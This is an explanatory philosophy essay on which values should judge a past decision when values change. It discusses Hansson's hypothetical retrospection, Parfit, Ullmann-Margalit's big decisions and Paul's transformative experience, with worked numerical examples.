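# Whose values should judge a past decision when values have changed

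## What is the problem of whose standards judge?

A retrospective judgement is an assessment of a past decision. A court makes one when it rules on a surgeon's conduct, and so does a fifty-year-old lawyer who wonders whether law was the right career. Every such judgement requires information, such as what the surgeon knew and what happened to the patient. It also requires a judging standard, the set of values that determines whether a decision counts as good or permissible.

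When the person who made a decision and the person reviewing it hold the same values, people seldom notice which values they are using to judge it. The question matters once values have changed. The lawyer may have cared about money at twenty-five and free time at fifty, so the same decision, on the same facts, can be right by the first set of values and wrong by the second. Sometimes the decision itself caused the change, as when twenty-five years of legal work may have made the lawyer approve of legal work. In that case, a person choosing an option is also partly choosing the values they will later use to judge it.

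This also matters before a decision, because people often test an option by imagining how they will look back on it.

### Hypothetical retrospection

In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Sven Ove Hansson (2007) turned that everyday habit into a method for decisions under risk. Risk analysts usually choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. By this measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is as bad as one certain death. Hansson objects that a company whose plant has exploded hardly ever defends itself by saying that the explosion was part of a favourable calculation. He wanted a way of deciding that would still look defensible after things had gone wrong.

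For each option, the decision-maker considers several branches, each a possible course of events from the decision to the moment of review. She imagines herself at that moment, looking back over the whole branch, including both how things came about and how they ended, and asks whether the decision was morally acceptable. She may use only the information she had when she chose. In Hansson's wording, the argument must run "Given what I then knew" and never "Given what I now know".

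That restriction separates hypothetical retrospection from trying to avoid regret. Someone who declines to invest in a risky company may regret it when the shares soar, and still think he was right to decline, given what he knew. The reviewer may also appeal to branches that did not happen. Hansson describes a factory owner who puts an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. No fire breaks out, but the owner can still defend the purchase because, at the time, there were branches in which the alarm would have saved lives.

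Nobody can examine every branch, so Hansson advises looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. The reviews should also be fair to all the options. If the choice is between 10,000 euros in a month and a lottery ticket that pays out in a year, a review after one month would come too early to judge the ticket.

The decision rule has two parts. If some option is acceptable in every review of it, choose such an option. If none is, choose the one whose worst violation is smallest. Hansson writes f(a,v) for the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, a viewpoint being a moment in a particular branch. A score of 0 means no violation. The rule is to find the largest f(a,v) for each option and to pick an option for which that largest value is lowest. With some invented scores, and with the factory owner now facing a harder choice than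 in Hansson's story, it works like this:

| Option | f if there is no fire | f if there is a fire | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Alarm | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sprinklers | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No option is free of failings in both branches, so the owner buys the alarm. Probabilities still affect each score. The less likely a fire was, the easier it is to excuse the lack of sprinklers, and the lower the score for that failing.

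Computer scientists who have programmed the method use a different second part. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, fall back on the option that is most acceptable in its most probable branches. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes falling back on the option least likely to end in a negative review. If fires are rare and any score above 0 makes a review negative, both rules would leave the factory owner with no protection. Hansson's version is more cautious about grave failings in unlikely branches.

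### Changed information and changed values

Hansson's restriction rules out one kind of hindsight, the use of facts that came to light later. It does not by itself determine which values the reviewer should use, because "given what I then knew" restricts only the knowledge and leaves open what "should" means in the rest of the sentence.

The investor might instead have bought shares in an arms manufacturer, knowing exactly what it made, and condemned the purchase ten years later because he had become a pacifist. He would have learned nothing new about the company. If he could send his younger self a full report of those ten years, the younger man might still buy the shares. As a rough test, the disagreement is about values if the later information would not have changed the earlier verdict, and otherwise it is about information.

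Hansson relies on a distinction from a 1998 article by M. Weber between regret at how things turned out and regret at having had a reason, at the time, to choose differently. Only the second kind counts in hypothetical retrospection. The pacifist's regret is of this kind, since he thinks he had a good reason at the time and ignored it. The distinction therefore excludes hindsight about facts but not hindsight about values, so Hansson needs a separate rule that the reviewer must use the values held at the time of deliberation.

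Changes in knowledge and changes in values often happen together. A manager who let staff smoke at their desks in 1960 looks bad today partly because people know more about second-hand smoke, and partly because they now think employers owe their staff clean air. Without the new knowledge, people would judge the manager less harshly, but they might still disapprove.

Changed values are also different from moral uncertainty, where someone does not know which moral theory is right. Kolker and colleagues' program can apply several theories at once, such as one that adds up benefits and one that forbids certain acts. But it takes a single list of utilities and a single list of forbidden states for the whole problem, so the values used under each theory are the same whichever branch comes about.

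### What can change between the choice and the review

Personal preferences (what someone likes or wants for their own life) and moral values (one person's or a society's shared norms) both change, but they affect judgments of the past differently. Someone who has lost the taste for meat doesn't object to having eaten it ten years ago. Someone who has come to believe that eating animals is wrong probably does, and may also object to other people having eaten them. Hansson thinks it is often reasonable to allow for a predicted change in one's preferences, but not to apply moral values that one merely expects to acquire. He admits that the border between preferences and moral values is not always clear.

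When a society's norms change, the people reviewing a past decision may never have held the old ones. A school board judging the canings of 1950, for example, may have no members who ever approved of caning. In that case, the older values are harder to reconstruct, and no one on the board has changed their mind.

The people can change too. The decision-maker may have died, or may no longer be able to reason about the matter. For such cases, Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator with the same moral standards as the original agent. The people who live with the results may also be different from those who were there at the start. A dam built eighty years ago displaced some families and now supplies water to people born since, some of whom would never have existed if their grandparents had not moved for the construction work. A survey of today's residents would include many who are glad of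 the dam and leave out most of the people it displaced.

### Five candidate judges

There are at least five answers to the question of whose values should do the judging.

- The values held at the choice. The present-values standard is the rule that a decision answers to the values its maker holds when deliberating. Hansson adopts it for moral values, on the ground that no others bind the decision-maker at that point.
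- The values held at the review. Under the later-values standard, a decision answers to the values held in the branch that came about, at the time when someone looks back.
- The values of those affected. A parent decides for a child and a government for its citizens, and neither need share the values of the people who bear the consequences. This answer still leaves a question of timing, because the values of those affected can change as well.
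- A combination. A blog post, Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the collective and owes the others some consideration, though it may be allowed to give its own values a bit more weight.
- An idealised standard. The judge here is the set of values that people would hold if they were fully informed and reasoned well, or, in a stronger version, whatever is in fact worth valuing. It may be that nobody has ever held these values.

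They will often agree. Almost any standard condemns a surgeon who operated drunk.

### Ana's choice

An invented example shows how the first two can differ. Ana can stay in the city or move to a farm. By her present values, staying scores 6 and moving scores 4. She knows that farm life would change her values, and that by her new values staying would score 2 and moving would score 8. If she stays, her values will not change.

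| Values used to judge | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's present values, which she keeps if she stays | 6 | 4 |
| Ana's values if she moves | 2 | 8 |

The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, uses a grid of this kind to ask which of two lives is better for a person whose attitudes depend on the life she leads. Each row shows the attitudes she has if she leads one of the lives, and each column shows her attitudes towards one of them. His question is about well-being, but the same grid works for judging decisions.

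An option's failing is defined here as the gap between its score and the best available score, under the values used to judge it. This gap serves as f(a,v). Hansson's f measures moral violations, and the example becomes a moral case if Ana's father lives in the city and the scores record how well each option meets what she thinks she owes him and others.

Under the present-values standard, only the top row counts. Staying has a failing of 0 and moving has a failing of 2, so the test favours staying. Moving still has a failing of 2 when Ana imagines the review taking place on the farm, because she would still judge by her present values there.

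The later-values standard judges each option by the values Ana would have after choosing it. If she stays, she will have the values in the top row, which favor staying by 6 to 4. If she moves, she will have the values in the bottom row, which favor moving by 8 to 2. Both options have a failing of 0 and are acceptable in every review of them, so the test rules out neither. Whichever she chooses, Ana will be satisfied afterwards that she did the right thing.

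Bykvist would break the tie by comparing only the 8 and the 6, since on his view what matters is how much a person would favour each life while leading it. This requires the two rows to share a scale. If the scores in the bottom row are halved, to 1 and 4, the Ana on the farm still prefers the farm, and the later-values standard still passes both options, but the comparison across the rows now favours staying, 6 to 4. Bykvist believes that such comparisons make sense, and points out that people say things like "Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath". Hansson's rule, applied to Ana under either standard, does not require comparisons across the rows as long as some option has no failing.

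The tie also depends on the change being certain and the review coming late enough. Suppose moving might leave Ana's values unchanged. Moving then has a second branch, in which she lives on the farm with her old values and scores it 4, against 6 for staying. Moving fails by 2 in that branch, while staying fails in none, so even the later-values standard now favors staying. The same happens if one of the reviews takes place after her first winter, before her new values have formed. Hansson's method allows reviews partway along a branch. The machine version looks back only from the end points, a simplification that *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* acknowledges, so it would leave out the review after the first winter.

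Ana's move is a self-validating choice, meaning that it rates well by the values it brings about. A self-frustrating choice rates badly by the values it brings about. Moving would be self-frustrating if the farm's solitude led Ana to value company and to score staying 9 and moving 3. That case is easy, because moving also rates worse than staying by her present values.

The later-values standard can't decide between options when it passes or fails all of them. In one of Bykvist's examples, a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he ends up leading. Both choices are self-validating, so the standard passes both. In another, a person who marries will develop exacting ideals of marriage and wish to be single, but if single will have more relaxed ideals and wish to be married. Both choices are self-frustrating, so the standard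 fails both. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), on what it is prudent to do when actions shape preferences, also starts from this dilemma. The second part of Hansson's rule may not help either. In the scores Bykvist gives for a case of this type, the person leading one life rates it at -2 and the alternative at 0, and the person leading the other life rates it at 6 and the alternative at 8, so each option falls short by 2.

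Hare and Hedden, in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use similar labels for something else. They discuss theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. In their cases, what she ought to do changes with her belief about her choice, and her values can stay the same.

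## Why judge a choice by the values held when it is made?

Hansson's argument for the present-values standard starts from the moral values a person has when she decides what to do. He writes that "these are the only values that I am then bound by". She may expect to have other values in ten years, but if she does not endorse them now, she has no reason to apply them. Her imagined review is therefore counterfactual, a judgement about what she would think later if her values had stayed the same.

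He also thinks the rule causes little trouble in practice, because people find it difficult to imagine how they would reason if they had different moral values. This is the weaker part of the case. Lawyers prepare for trial by arguing the other side, and a woman who has left a strict church can usually say what its members would think of her divorce. If this difficulty were the only ground for the rule, the rule would no longer hold whenever someone overcame it. The argument therefore depends on the claim about which values are binding.

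On a modest reading, that claim means that someone who now thinks an act is wrong cannot consistently treat it as permissible merely because she will approve of it later. On a strong reading, it means that no moral requirement applies to a person unless she accepts it. Hansson needs only the modest reading for a method of deliberation, and it is much easier to defend.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) defends it at greater length in *Reasons and Persons*, a book on rationality and personal identity. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If a rational person must give equal weight to all his present and future desires, the young man should think twice about signing a petition, in case it embarrasses the conservative he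 will become. Parfit rejects this requirement because the young man would then give equal weight to ideals he thinks justified and ideals he thinks contemptible.

Parfit compares values with beliefs. A person cannot honestly say "this is true, but I do not believe it", but can say "this is true, and one day I may stop believing it". Similarly, a person can expect to lose a value without holding it any less firmly now. Parfit thinks the comparison is clearest for moral beliefs, especially if they can be true or false. Someone who regards all values as strong likings has less reason to find it absurd to give equal weight to values held at different times.

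This rule limits what Hansson's project can achieve. He wanted decisions that people could still defend in hindsight, but because his method holds values fixed, it can protect a decision against bad luck and not against a change in values. The man who bought shares in an arms manufacturer may pass every hypothetical review and still condemn himself when he actually looks back. Hansson knew of this problem from earlier debates. John Rawls had proposed that a rational person should act so that he need never blame himself, and Bernard Williams had replied that this ignores changes in what people want.

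### Later preferences as facts to weigh

Hansson's exception for expected changes in preferences is consistent with his rule, because a decision-maker can treat her future preferences as facts to consider while still judging her options by the values she holds when she chooses.

Suppose Omar, at fifty-five, is buying the flat he will grow old in. He likes noise and late bars, but he expects to want quiet at seventy-five. He cares now about being comfortable then, so the expected wish for quiet counts just as the expected state of his knees does. Suppose he also expects to become a snob, as his father did, and to think it wrong to live among poor people, a view he now finds contemptible. He can still count his later unease in a mixed street as a drawback, perhaps a small one, without accepting that the street is a bad place to live. If we judged the choice by his later values, the snobbery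 itself would help determine which street was the right one.

Omar would have more freedom to act on his present preferences if he had only a vague idea of what he would want at seventy-five. Hansson describes a similar case, in which a man is buying his wife a theatre ticket. If he knows which of two plays she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it, but if he has only a vague idea, he may feel free to pick the one he prefers himself.

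All this assumes that Omar's present values give some weight to his later comfort. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. A fall could leave him disabled and in pain for life, and he doesn't care. Subjectivists think a person's reasons come from what she desires or cares about, and most of them hold that future pain gives the mountaineer a reason for caution only if caution would serve some desire he has now. David Sobel disagrees. He proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about.

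Shemmer thinks Sobel's principle requires too much. If someone expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money, it seems odd that he should have to start building that fortune now. The future reasons will be his own, but that doesn't mean he must act on them already. Shemmer also thinks the usual subjectivist view requires too little, because many people believe they should look after their future health even when they would much rather ignore it. He proposes that present concerns can justify a policy of protecting future interests, and that this policy should have priority over passing desires, much as a constitution has priority over ordinary laws and is harder to amend.

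This fits the present-values standard well, since a person's values can differ from what she most wants at a given moment. A climber who cares about his future but forgets it on the cliff edge fails by his own values. But Shemmer still grounds all reasons in present desires, so a climber with no concern for his future would escape criticism. Anyone who thinks this second climber also has a reason to use a rope needs a source of reasons other than his present values.

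### Where preferences end and moral values begin

The exception is hard to apply where the line between preferences and moral values is blurred. Parfit's discussion of past desires suggests two tests.

One way to tell a change in values from a change in preference is to ask whether the person has changed her mind about what is worth wanting. From age seven to twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet. He later lost the desire without coming to think poetry any less worthwhile, so by this test he lost a preference. The arms investor who became a pacifist did change his mind, so by this test his values changed.

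The other test is whether someone wants a thing only if she still wants it when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if she still feels like it by then. But someone who thinks she must keep a promise thinks she must keep it even if she stops caring about promises. By this test, Parfit's wish to be a poet looks more like a value, because he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. The two tests give different results for his wish, and probably for many other ambitions and attachments.

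How a value is classified can settle a case, even when the scores stay the same. In the example of Ana, her present values favoured staying in the city by 6 to 4, and the values she would acquire on the farm favoured moving by 8 to 2. If her love of city life is a taste, she may take into account that she will come to love the farm. Moving is then the better choice, because she would rate life on the farm at 8 and life in the city at 6, provided the two scales are comparable. If the scores instead record what she thinks she owes her father, Hansson's rule excludes the later values, and she should stay.

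Ana could cheat by calling her duty a taste. To check, we can ask how she would judge other people in her position. If she would think less of a neighbour who left an elderly father and moved to the country, her duty is probably a moral value. Nagel's young man is harder to classify, since he might despise respectable people or just find them dull. Nagel allows that he may give his future values no weight, or may treat both his present and future values as preferences, under the principle that people should live in whatever style they choose.

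### The imagined reviewer

An engineer who designs a nuclear waste store will not be alive if it leaks in 300 years. For such cases, Hansson uses a stand-in evaluator who shares the engineer's moral standards. He presents this as an exception, since people who use his method otherwise imagine only situations that could really occur. He also expects very distant reviews to be rare, because the effects of choosing one option over another become less certain further into the future and the differences in value between branches typically shrink.

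However, the stand-in applies to more cases than Hansson uses it for. In the branch where Ana is happy on the farm, she is alive and well but no longer holds her old values, so under the present-values standard she must imagine someone who still holds them looking back. The same is true whenever values change, so a review of this kind is not a prediction of what anyone will think.

Hansson argues that imagining how a decision will look in hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and can therefore change its result. He is answering the objection that this exercise seems to add nothing, because an engineer who uses only the knowledge and values she has today could assess the options directly. He compares it to looking at a decision from the point of view of the other people involved. A risk manager who imagines the morning after an explosion has to think about who was exposed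 to the danger, who exposed them and who benefited. These details tend to disappear when an analyst adds up statistical lives.

This psychological claim is plausible, but Hansson had no data from applications of the method, and he leaves open whether it would help people agree. He does report that after real accidents people argue mostly about who should have taken a precaution, and much less about what it should have been. A vivid picture can also distort, for example by making an unlikely danger seem likely. The method also makes people search for the branch in which each option would be hardest to defend, and this benefit does not depend on vividness.

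Hansson's reply also makes it less clear what counts as a present value. Suppose a plant manager thinks a small risk to the night shift is acceptable, but changes her mind when she imagines explaining it to a worker's widow. The manager may have discovered what her values implied all along, or she may have acquired a new one. Hansson describes his method as a way to sharpen moral intuitions, which suggests the first interpretation. If that is right, the standard for judging her choice is the set of values she holds after careful reflection, which may differ from the set she started with.

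### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Some people want their present values to control what they do later, as well as how they judge what they do now. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her himself. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

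A person who receives a promise can usually cancel it if he is of sound mind. A friend who has promised a smoker never to give him a cigarette may ignore his later pleas, but Parfit says this is because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The landowner's judgement is clear, so if his wife is still bound by her promise, Parfit argues, it must be because the man now asking to cancel it is in some sense not the man she made it to.

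Parfit thinks there is such a sense. On the view of personal identity he favours, what matters in survival is psychological connections, including memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Historians divide a nation's history into periods, such as Anglo-Saxon and medieval England, at the points where the connections weaken. In the same way, a wife might divide her husband's life into successive selves and remain loyal to an earlier one.

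The story supports the present-values standard up to a point, since the young man doesn't seem irrational in signing the document, even though he expects to regret it. But the standard concerns how he should judge his own decision, and it doesn't follow that he may restrict the choices of someone who will be deciding later. In middle age he is deliberating again, with values that favour keeping the estate, and by Hansson's argument those are now the only values that bind him. By the values he holds at the time, he is right to sign when young and right to ask for his land back when older. The standard can't settle which decision should prevail, so his wife will have to decide by her own values.

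Readers may also sympathize with the young man more because he wants to help the peasants than because his values came first. If a young aristocrat who despised the peasants made his wife promise never to let him give them anything, and then became a socialist in middle age, far fewer readers would want her to keep the promise, even though the case has the same structure. The wording of the story may matter too. In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as his "later self". The 1984 version changes this to "corrupted later self", which implies that his values changed for the worse.

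In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that Parfit's story of the Russian landowner conflicts with his own account of promises. Parfit holds that people can bind only themselves by promising, and he finds it plausible that "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" would bind only the present self. If the older landowner is a different self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance, but if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise.

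The wife has changed too. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, so she may be a different self from the woman who made the promise, and no longer bound by it. Her marriage vow raises another problem, because if her husband's earlier self has in effect died, she may be his widow, and the document gives the power to revoke it to his wife. Beck also points out that a man who gives up socialism keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, which may leave him with some entitlement to release her from the promise.

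Beck's objection shows a problem with defending present values by dividing a life into selves. The more the older man resembles a stranger, the less authority he has over the young man's promise, but the more the young man's decision looks like something done to another person. Hansson himself holds that people have a prima facie right not to have others damage their property, which only strong reasons can override. The young man might answer that the peasants' need is such a reason, but he would then be relying on the merits of his ideals and not just on their having come first.

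### Expecting to learn

The Russian expects his ideals to decay, but people can also expect their values to improve. A newly qualified doctor may believe that ten years on the wards will teach her things about dignity and suffering that she cannot yet appreciate. It seems perverse for her to insist on judging her choices by the values she holds as a beginner.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule about belief, known as reflection, that helps make this objection precise. Under this rule, a person's present confidence in a claim should match the confidence she expects to have later. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Sunday, she should be 70 per cent confident today. In symbols, P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r, where P is her degree of confidence. The rule is plausible if she will reach the later belief by learning something and reasoning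 well, but not if she expects to reach it by getting drunk. Under a parallel rule for values, the doctor should defer now to the values she expects to learn.

People are often unsure whether a change in their values would be learning. Suppose a council planner must choose between building houses on a marsh and leaving it alone. By his present values, building is better by 2. He expects to care more about wildlife after some years in the job, and by those later values leaving the marsh alone is better by 3. Let p be the chance that this change would be learning, in which case his later values are right, and assume that otherwise his present values are right. The expected advantage of leaving the marsh alone is then 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, which is positive when p is greater than 0.4. At p = 0.45 he should leave the marsh alone, although he still thinks building is more likely to be right.

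The result assumes that a unit on the later scale matters as much as a unit on the present one. If it matters only half as much, B's advantage falls from 3 to 1.5, and p must exceed about 0.57. The calculation also omits changes that are neither learning nor error. A person can drift from one worthwhile concern to another, as Parfit did when he lost the desire to be a poet.

The usual reply is that the planner's present values justify this deference. He estimates p now, and he defers because he now wants to do what is right. Parfit makes a similar point about people who believe they are growing wiser. If such a person can predict a particular change of mind, and believes the later view will be better justified, he has "in effect already changed" his mind.

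That describes a planner whose p is close to 1. A planner at 0.45 has not changed his mind and is hedging in case he is wrong. The reply still works, but only if a person's present values include wanting to get things right and some view of how reliable her other values are. Such doubts are common in decisions about risk. Ibo van de Poel (2025) notes that these decisions can involve moral uncertainty as well as uncertainty about effects. A government may not know how to weigh individual rights against the greatest good of the greatest number, or economic effects against health.

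The reply has limits. A planner who is sure of himself sets p at 0, and the present-values standard then gives him no reason to reconsider. Someone may also expect to become wiser without knowing in which direction, as the young doctor probably does. She has no particular values to defer to yet, but she has a reason to put off irreversible decisions and ask older doctors what they think.

Parfit considers the sceptical thought that it is arrogant to assume that one's present values are the best justified. He notes that this thought applies to other people's values as well as one's own later ones. If a planner should give weight to the nature lover he may become because his later self is just as likely to be right, he should also give weight to every well-informed and rational person who is just as likely to be right. An ecologist who works for the council today has as good a claim as that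 later self. Parfit doesn't decide whether to accept the sceptical thought, since he also finds it absurd to say that people must not value more what they value more. Either way, a person's later values have no special authority just because they are hers.

### The sincere wrongdoer

Suppose an official sincerely believes that the families in a shanty town count for less than other citizens, and decides to put a chemical dump next to their homes. He follows Hansson's procedure properly, imagining the leak and the sick children, and still finds the decision acceptable, given what he knew and what he values. The decision passes every review, so the test permits it.

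Hansson offers hypothetical retrospection as a framework for moral argument, not a complete moral theory, and he does not claim that passing the test makes a decision right. He compares it to Rawls's original position, a device for reasoning in which people choose principles without knowing what place they will have in society. Rawls has separate principles for assessing what people do. The official's mistake is in the values he brings to the method, and Hansson leaves those to other arguments.

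Hansson supplies some of these arguments. He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that people may expose someone to a risk if she benefits from the wider social practice it is part of. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gets to drive. The families beside the dump bear the danger while others get the benefit, so the decision appears to fail this criterion. Hansson's book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) also treats prudent risk decisions and conflicts of risk in separate parts. But the official can run the test without accepting the criterion, and imagining the sick children in detail is the only part of the test that might make him reconsider.

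The strong reading of Hansson's claim would make this worse, because it would mean the official owed the families only the duties he accepted. On the modest reading, the claim concerns only how he should deliberate, and other people may judge him by different values. A minister who must decide fifteen years later whether to compensate the families is also deliberating, so by the same argument she is bound by her own values.

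## What if the choice changes the person who will judge it?

The official and the minister are different people, and neither got her values from the other. But in some private decisions, the choice shapes the values of the person who later judges it. Someone who enters a monastery at twenty will judge that decision at fifty with values the monastery helped to form.

### Big decisions

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Choosing a washing machine is a middle-sized decision, because the buyer has settled preferences and can compare the machines. In a small decision, such as taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl, a person has no reason to prefer any of the options and can only pick one. A big decision could change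 the very preferences a person would use to make it.

Ullmann-Margalit calls making a big decision "opting", and sets four conditions for it. First, the options must be likely to change the core of the person's beliefs and desires, fairly abruptly and through their own choice. A war or a death in the family can change someone as much, but it doesn't count as opting because they did not choose it. Second, going back must be impossible or ruinous. Third, the person must know all this, believing that they have a real choice between at least two options and that it will change them permanently. Fourth, the option they reject keeps a "shadow presence" in their life, and they may go on measuring their success against it. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII's choice to give up the throne and a gifted young person's choice between the piano and physics. She leaves out decisions that people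 make for others in an official role, such as a judge's sentence.

Converts and drifters fail the knowledge condition in different ways. A convert knows her life is about to change but feels she has no choice. Afterwards, she usually thinks her old life was wrong or even wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was a convert when he went to live as a peasant, whereas Mahler was closer to opting when he became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career. A drifter knows he is making decisions but does not realise that any of them is big.

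Ullmann-Margalit's argument about opting starts from a standard account of rational choice, on which an act is rational if it best satisfies a person's desires, given that person's beliefs. Those beliefs and desires are the person's "rationality base". Decision theorists can handle ordinary changes to it. For example, a woman who learns that the local school will close can use her other beliefs to work out how much less her house is worth. Opting changes too much at once, including how a person forms beliefs and desires. Ullmann-Margalit compares it to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces. People who opt can't calculate their new base from the old one, but they have only the old one to choose with. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that nobody can opt rationally, if that means finding the best option, but she leaves open whether people can opt reasonably.

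This argument combines two difficulties. The woman does not know what she will come to value, and even if she did, she would have no common basis for comparing her old values with her new ones. One of Ullmann-Margalit's own cases separates the two difficulties.

### The man who feared he would become dull

In a footnote to *Big Decisions* (2006), her later paper on the subject, she describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. She calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it, and wonders how anyone could say whether he chose right. "Who is asking?" she adds. "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

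The man had predicted how his preferences would change, so ignorance is not the main difficulty. He disliked quiet evenings, and he also disapproved of the person who would enjoy them. That disapproval is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Ullmann-Margalit supposes that such preferences are crucial to the story. They would settle the case if New Person enjoyed his evenings at home but wished he still found them dull, because he and Old Person would then agree about which preferences to have. But New Person approves of his new preferences, so the two disagree about that as well as about quiet evenings.

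Old Person can object that New Person's happiness proves very little, because it came with the change he wanted to avoid. A drug that made him dull and also pleased to be dull would have had the same effect. He could even deny that New Person's happiness benefits him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, a philosopher named Chan argued in 2019 that a believer's eternal happiness doesn't benefit the unbeliever he used to be, if faith has made him a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest. But no longer going to parties doesn't seem like enough to make Old Person a different person in that sense.

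The father can't fairly say that New Person is out of his mind. Ulysses could say that about his later self, who would hear the sirens and want to steer for the rocks, so he was right to bind himself to the mast. Ruth Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, treats the father's case as harder because both sets of preferences can be rational.

New Person can reply that he has lived both lives, while Old Person knew fatherhood only from watching his friends. This is a good reply if Old Person was wrong about what fathers' lives contain, but a weaker one if he had the facts right and simply cared more about wit and late nights than New Person does. New Person also remembers those nights with the tastes he has now, so he may know the old life less well than he thinks.

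His better reply is that Old Person decided to have the child. The footnote gives no reason for the decision. If the man weighed everything he cared about and found that something mattered more than the dullness, his choice was justified by the values he held at the time, and Old Person is complaining about a drawback he accepted. If he gave in to pressure from his parents, his choice was wrong by those values, and he was lucky to end up content. New Person would be equally content in both cases. If he had stayed childless, he would probably have approved of that too, so both options may have been self-validating.

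### Two kinds of transformation

The philosopher L. A. Paul revived interest in such choices. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* argues that a decision about whether to have a child is not rational if it rests on what the person imagines having a child would be like. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extends the argument to other choices and distinguishes two kinds of change. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without an experience of that kind. It is personally transformative if it changes her fundamentally, for example by changing her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is epistemically transformative but leaves most people otherwise unchanged. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways.

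Paul's best-known example is about becoming a vampire. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula appears at midnight with a one-time offer to make you one. You have already toured castles in Romania and talked to his charming minions, who think you should obviously accept. Her talk *The Transformative Experience* removes one moral objection by supposing that modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already turned, and they say it is the best thing ever. You still cannot know what a vampire's senses are like, or whether your friends love the life because it is good or because they now have the tastes of vampires.

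Each kind of transformation interferes with a different step in calculating expected utility. Suppose that Joan is deciding whether to have a child, and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that motherhood would go smoothly and a 0.3 chance that it would be hard. The expected utility of having a child is then

0.7 × u(smooth) + 0.3 × u(hard),

where u is the value she gives to each outcome. If she cannot know what either would be like, and its value depends largely on what it is like, she has nothing to put in place of the two values. Her probabilities may be excellent, but the sum has no result. This is the problem of knowledge.

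Now suppose someone could tell her exactly what both outcomes would be like. By her present values, smooth motherhood scores 4, hard motherhood scores -6 and staying childless scores 3. Having a child then has an expected utility of 2.8 - 1.8 = 1, so she should stay childless. By the values she would have as a mother, smooth motherhood scores 9, hard motherhood scores 2 and childlessness scores 1. Having a child then has an expected utility of 6.3 + 0.6 = 6.9, so she should have one. Both calculations are complete, but their answers conflict, and the formula does not specify which set of values to use. This is the problem of the judge, and it remains even if she can predict perfectly how her values will change.

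### Choosing to find out

Paul's own solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that Joan should stop asking how good motherhood would be and ask whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. Krister Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, points out that this discovery is supposed to have its value whether the experience turns out to be good or bad. Joan can therefore assess it in advance. She can rationally have a child if she wants the discovery more than she wants to keep her present life, and rationally decline if she doesn't.

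Chang thinks this misdescribes the choice. Someone deciding whether to have a child is deciding whether to bring a person into the world, and it would be odd to treat that as a decision about whether to learn something. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that the proposal gives no way to rank one discovery above another. A woman torn between a convent and a family would learn who she might become in either case, so wanting to find out gives her no reason to prefer one of them.

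The proposal relies on Joan's present values to judge her choice but gives no argument for doing so. Joan would act on the curiosity she has now, and she might lose it. At forty, devoted to her daughter, she could easily think that curiosity had been a poor reason to have a child. Her earlier and later values would then differ on the worth of discovery, much as they might have differed on the worth of motherhood.

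The proposal also makes it too easy to count the choice as a success in hindsight. If Joan had a child to find out what it was like, she succeeded, even if she is miserable. This may not matter for Paul's purpose, which is to explain how someone can choose rationally and authentically at the outset. But a fifty-year-old who wonders whether she should have become a mother will not get much of an answer by recalling that she found out what motherhood is like.

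### Asking people who have done it

Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that parenthood is less mysterious than Paul claims. Before Harman had a child, she had loved a sister seven years younger and watched a close friend raise a baby. Motherhood felt much as she had expected. She had not known whether it would be easy or difficult, but she had known a good deal about what each would be like. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, adds that what an experience is like depends on ordinary facts about it and about the person who has it. Many childless people already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money.

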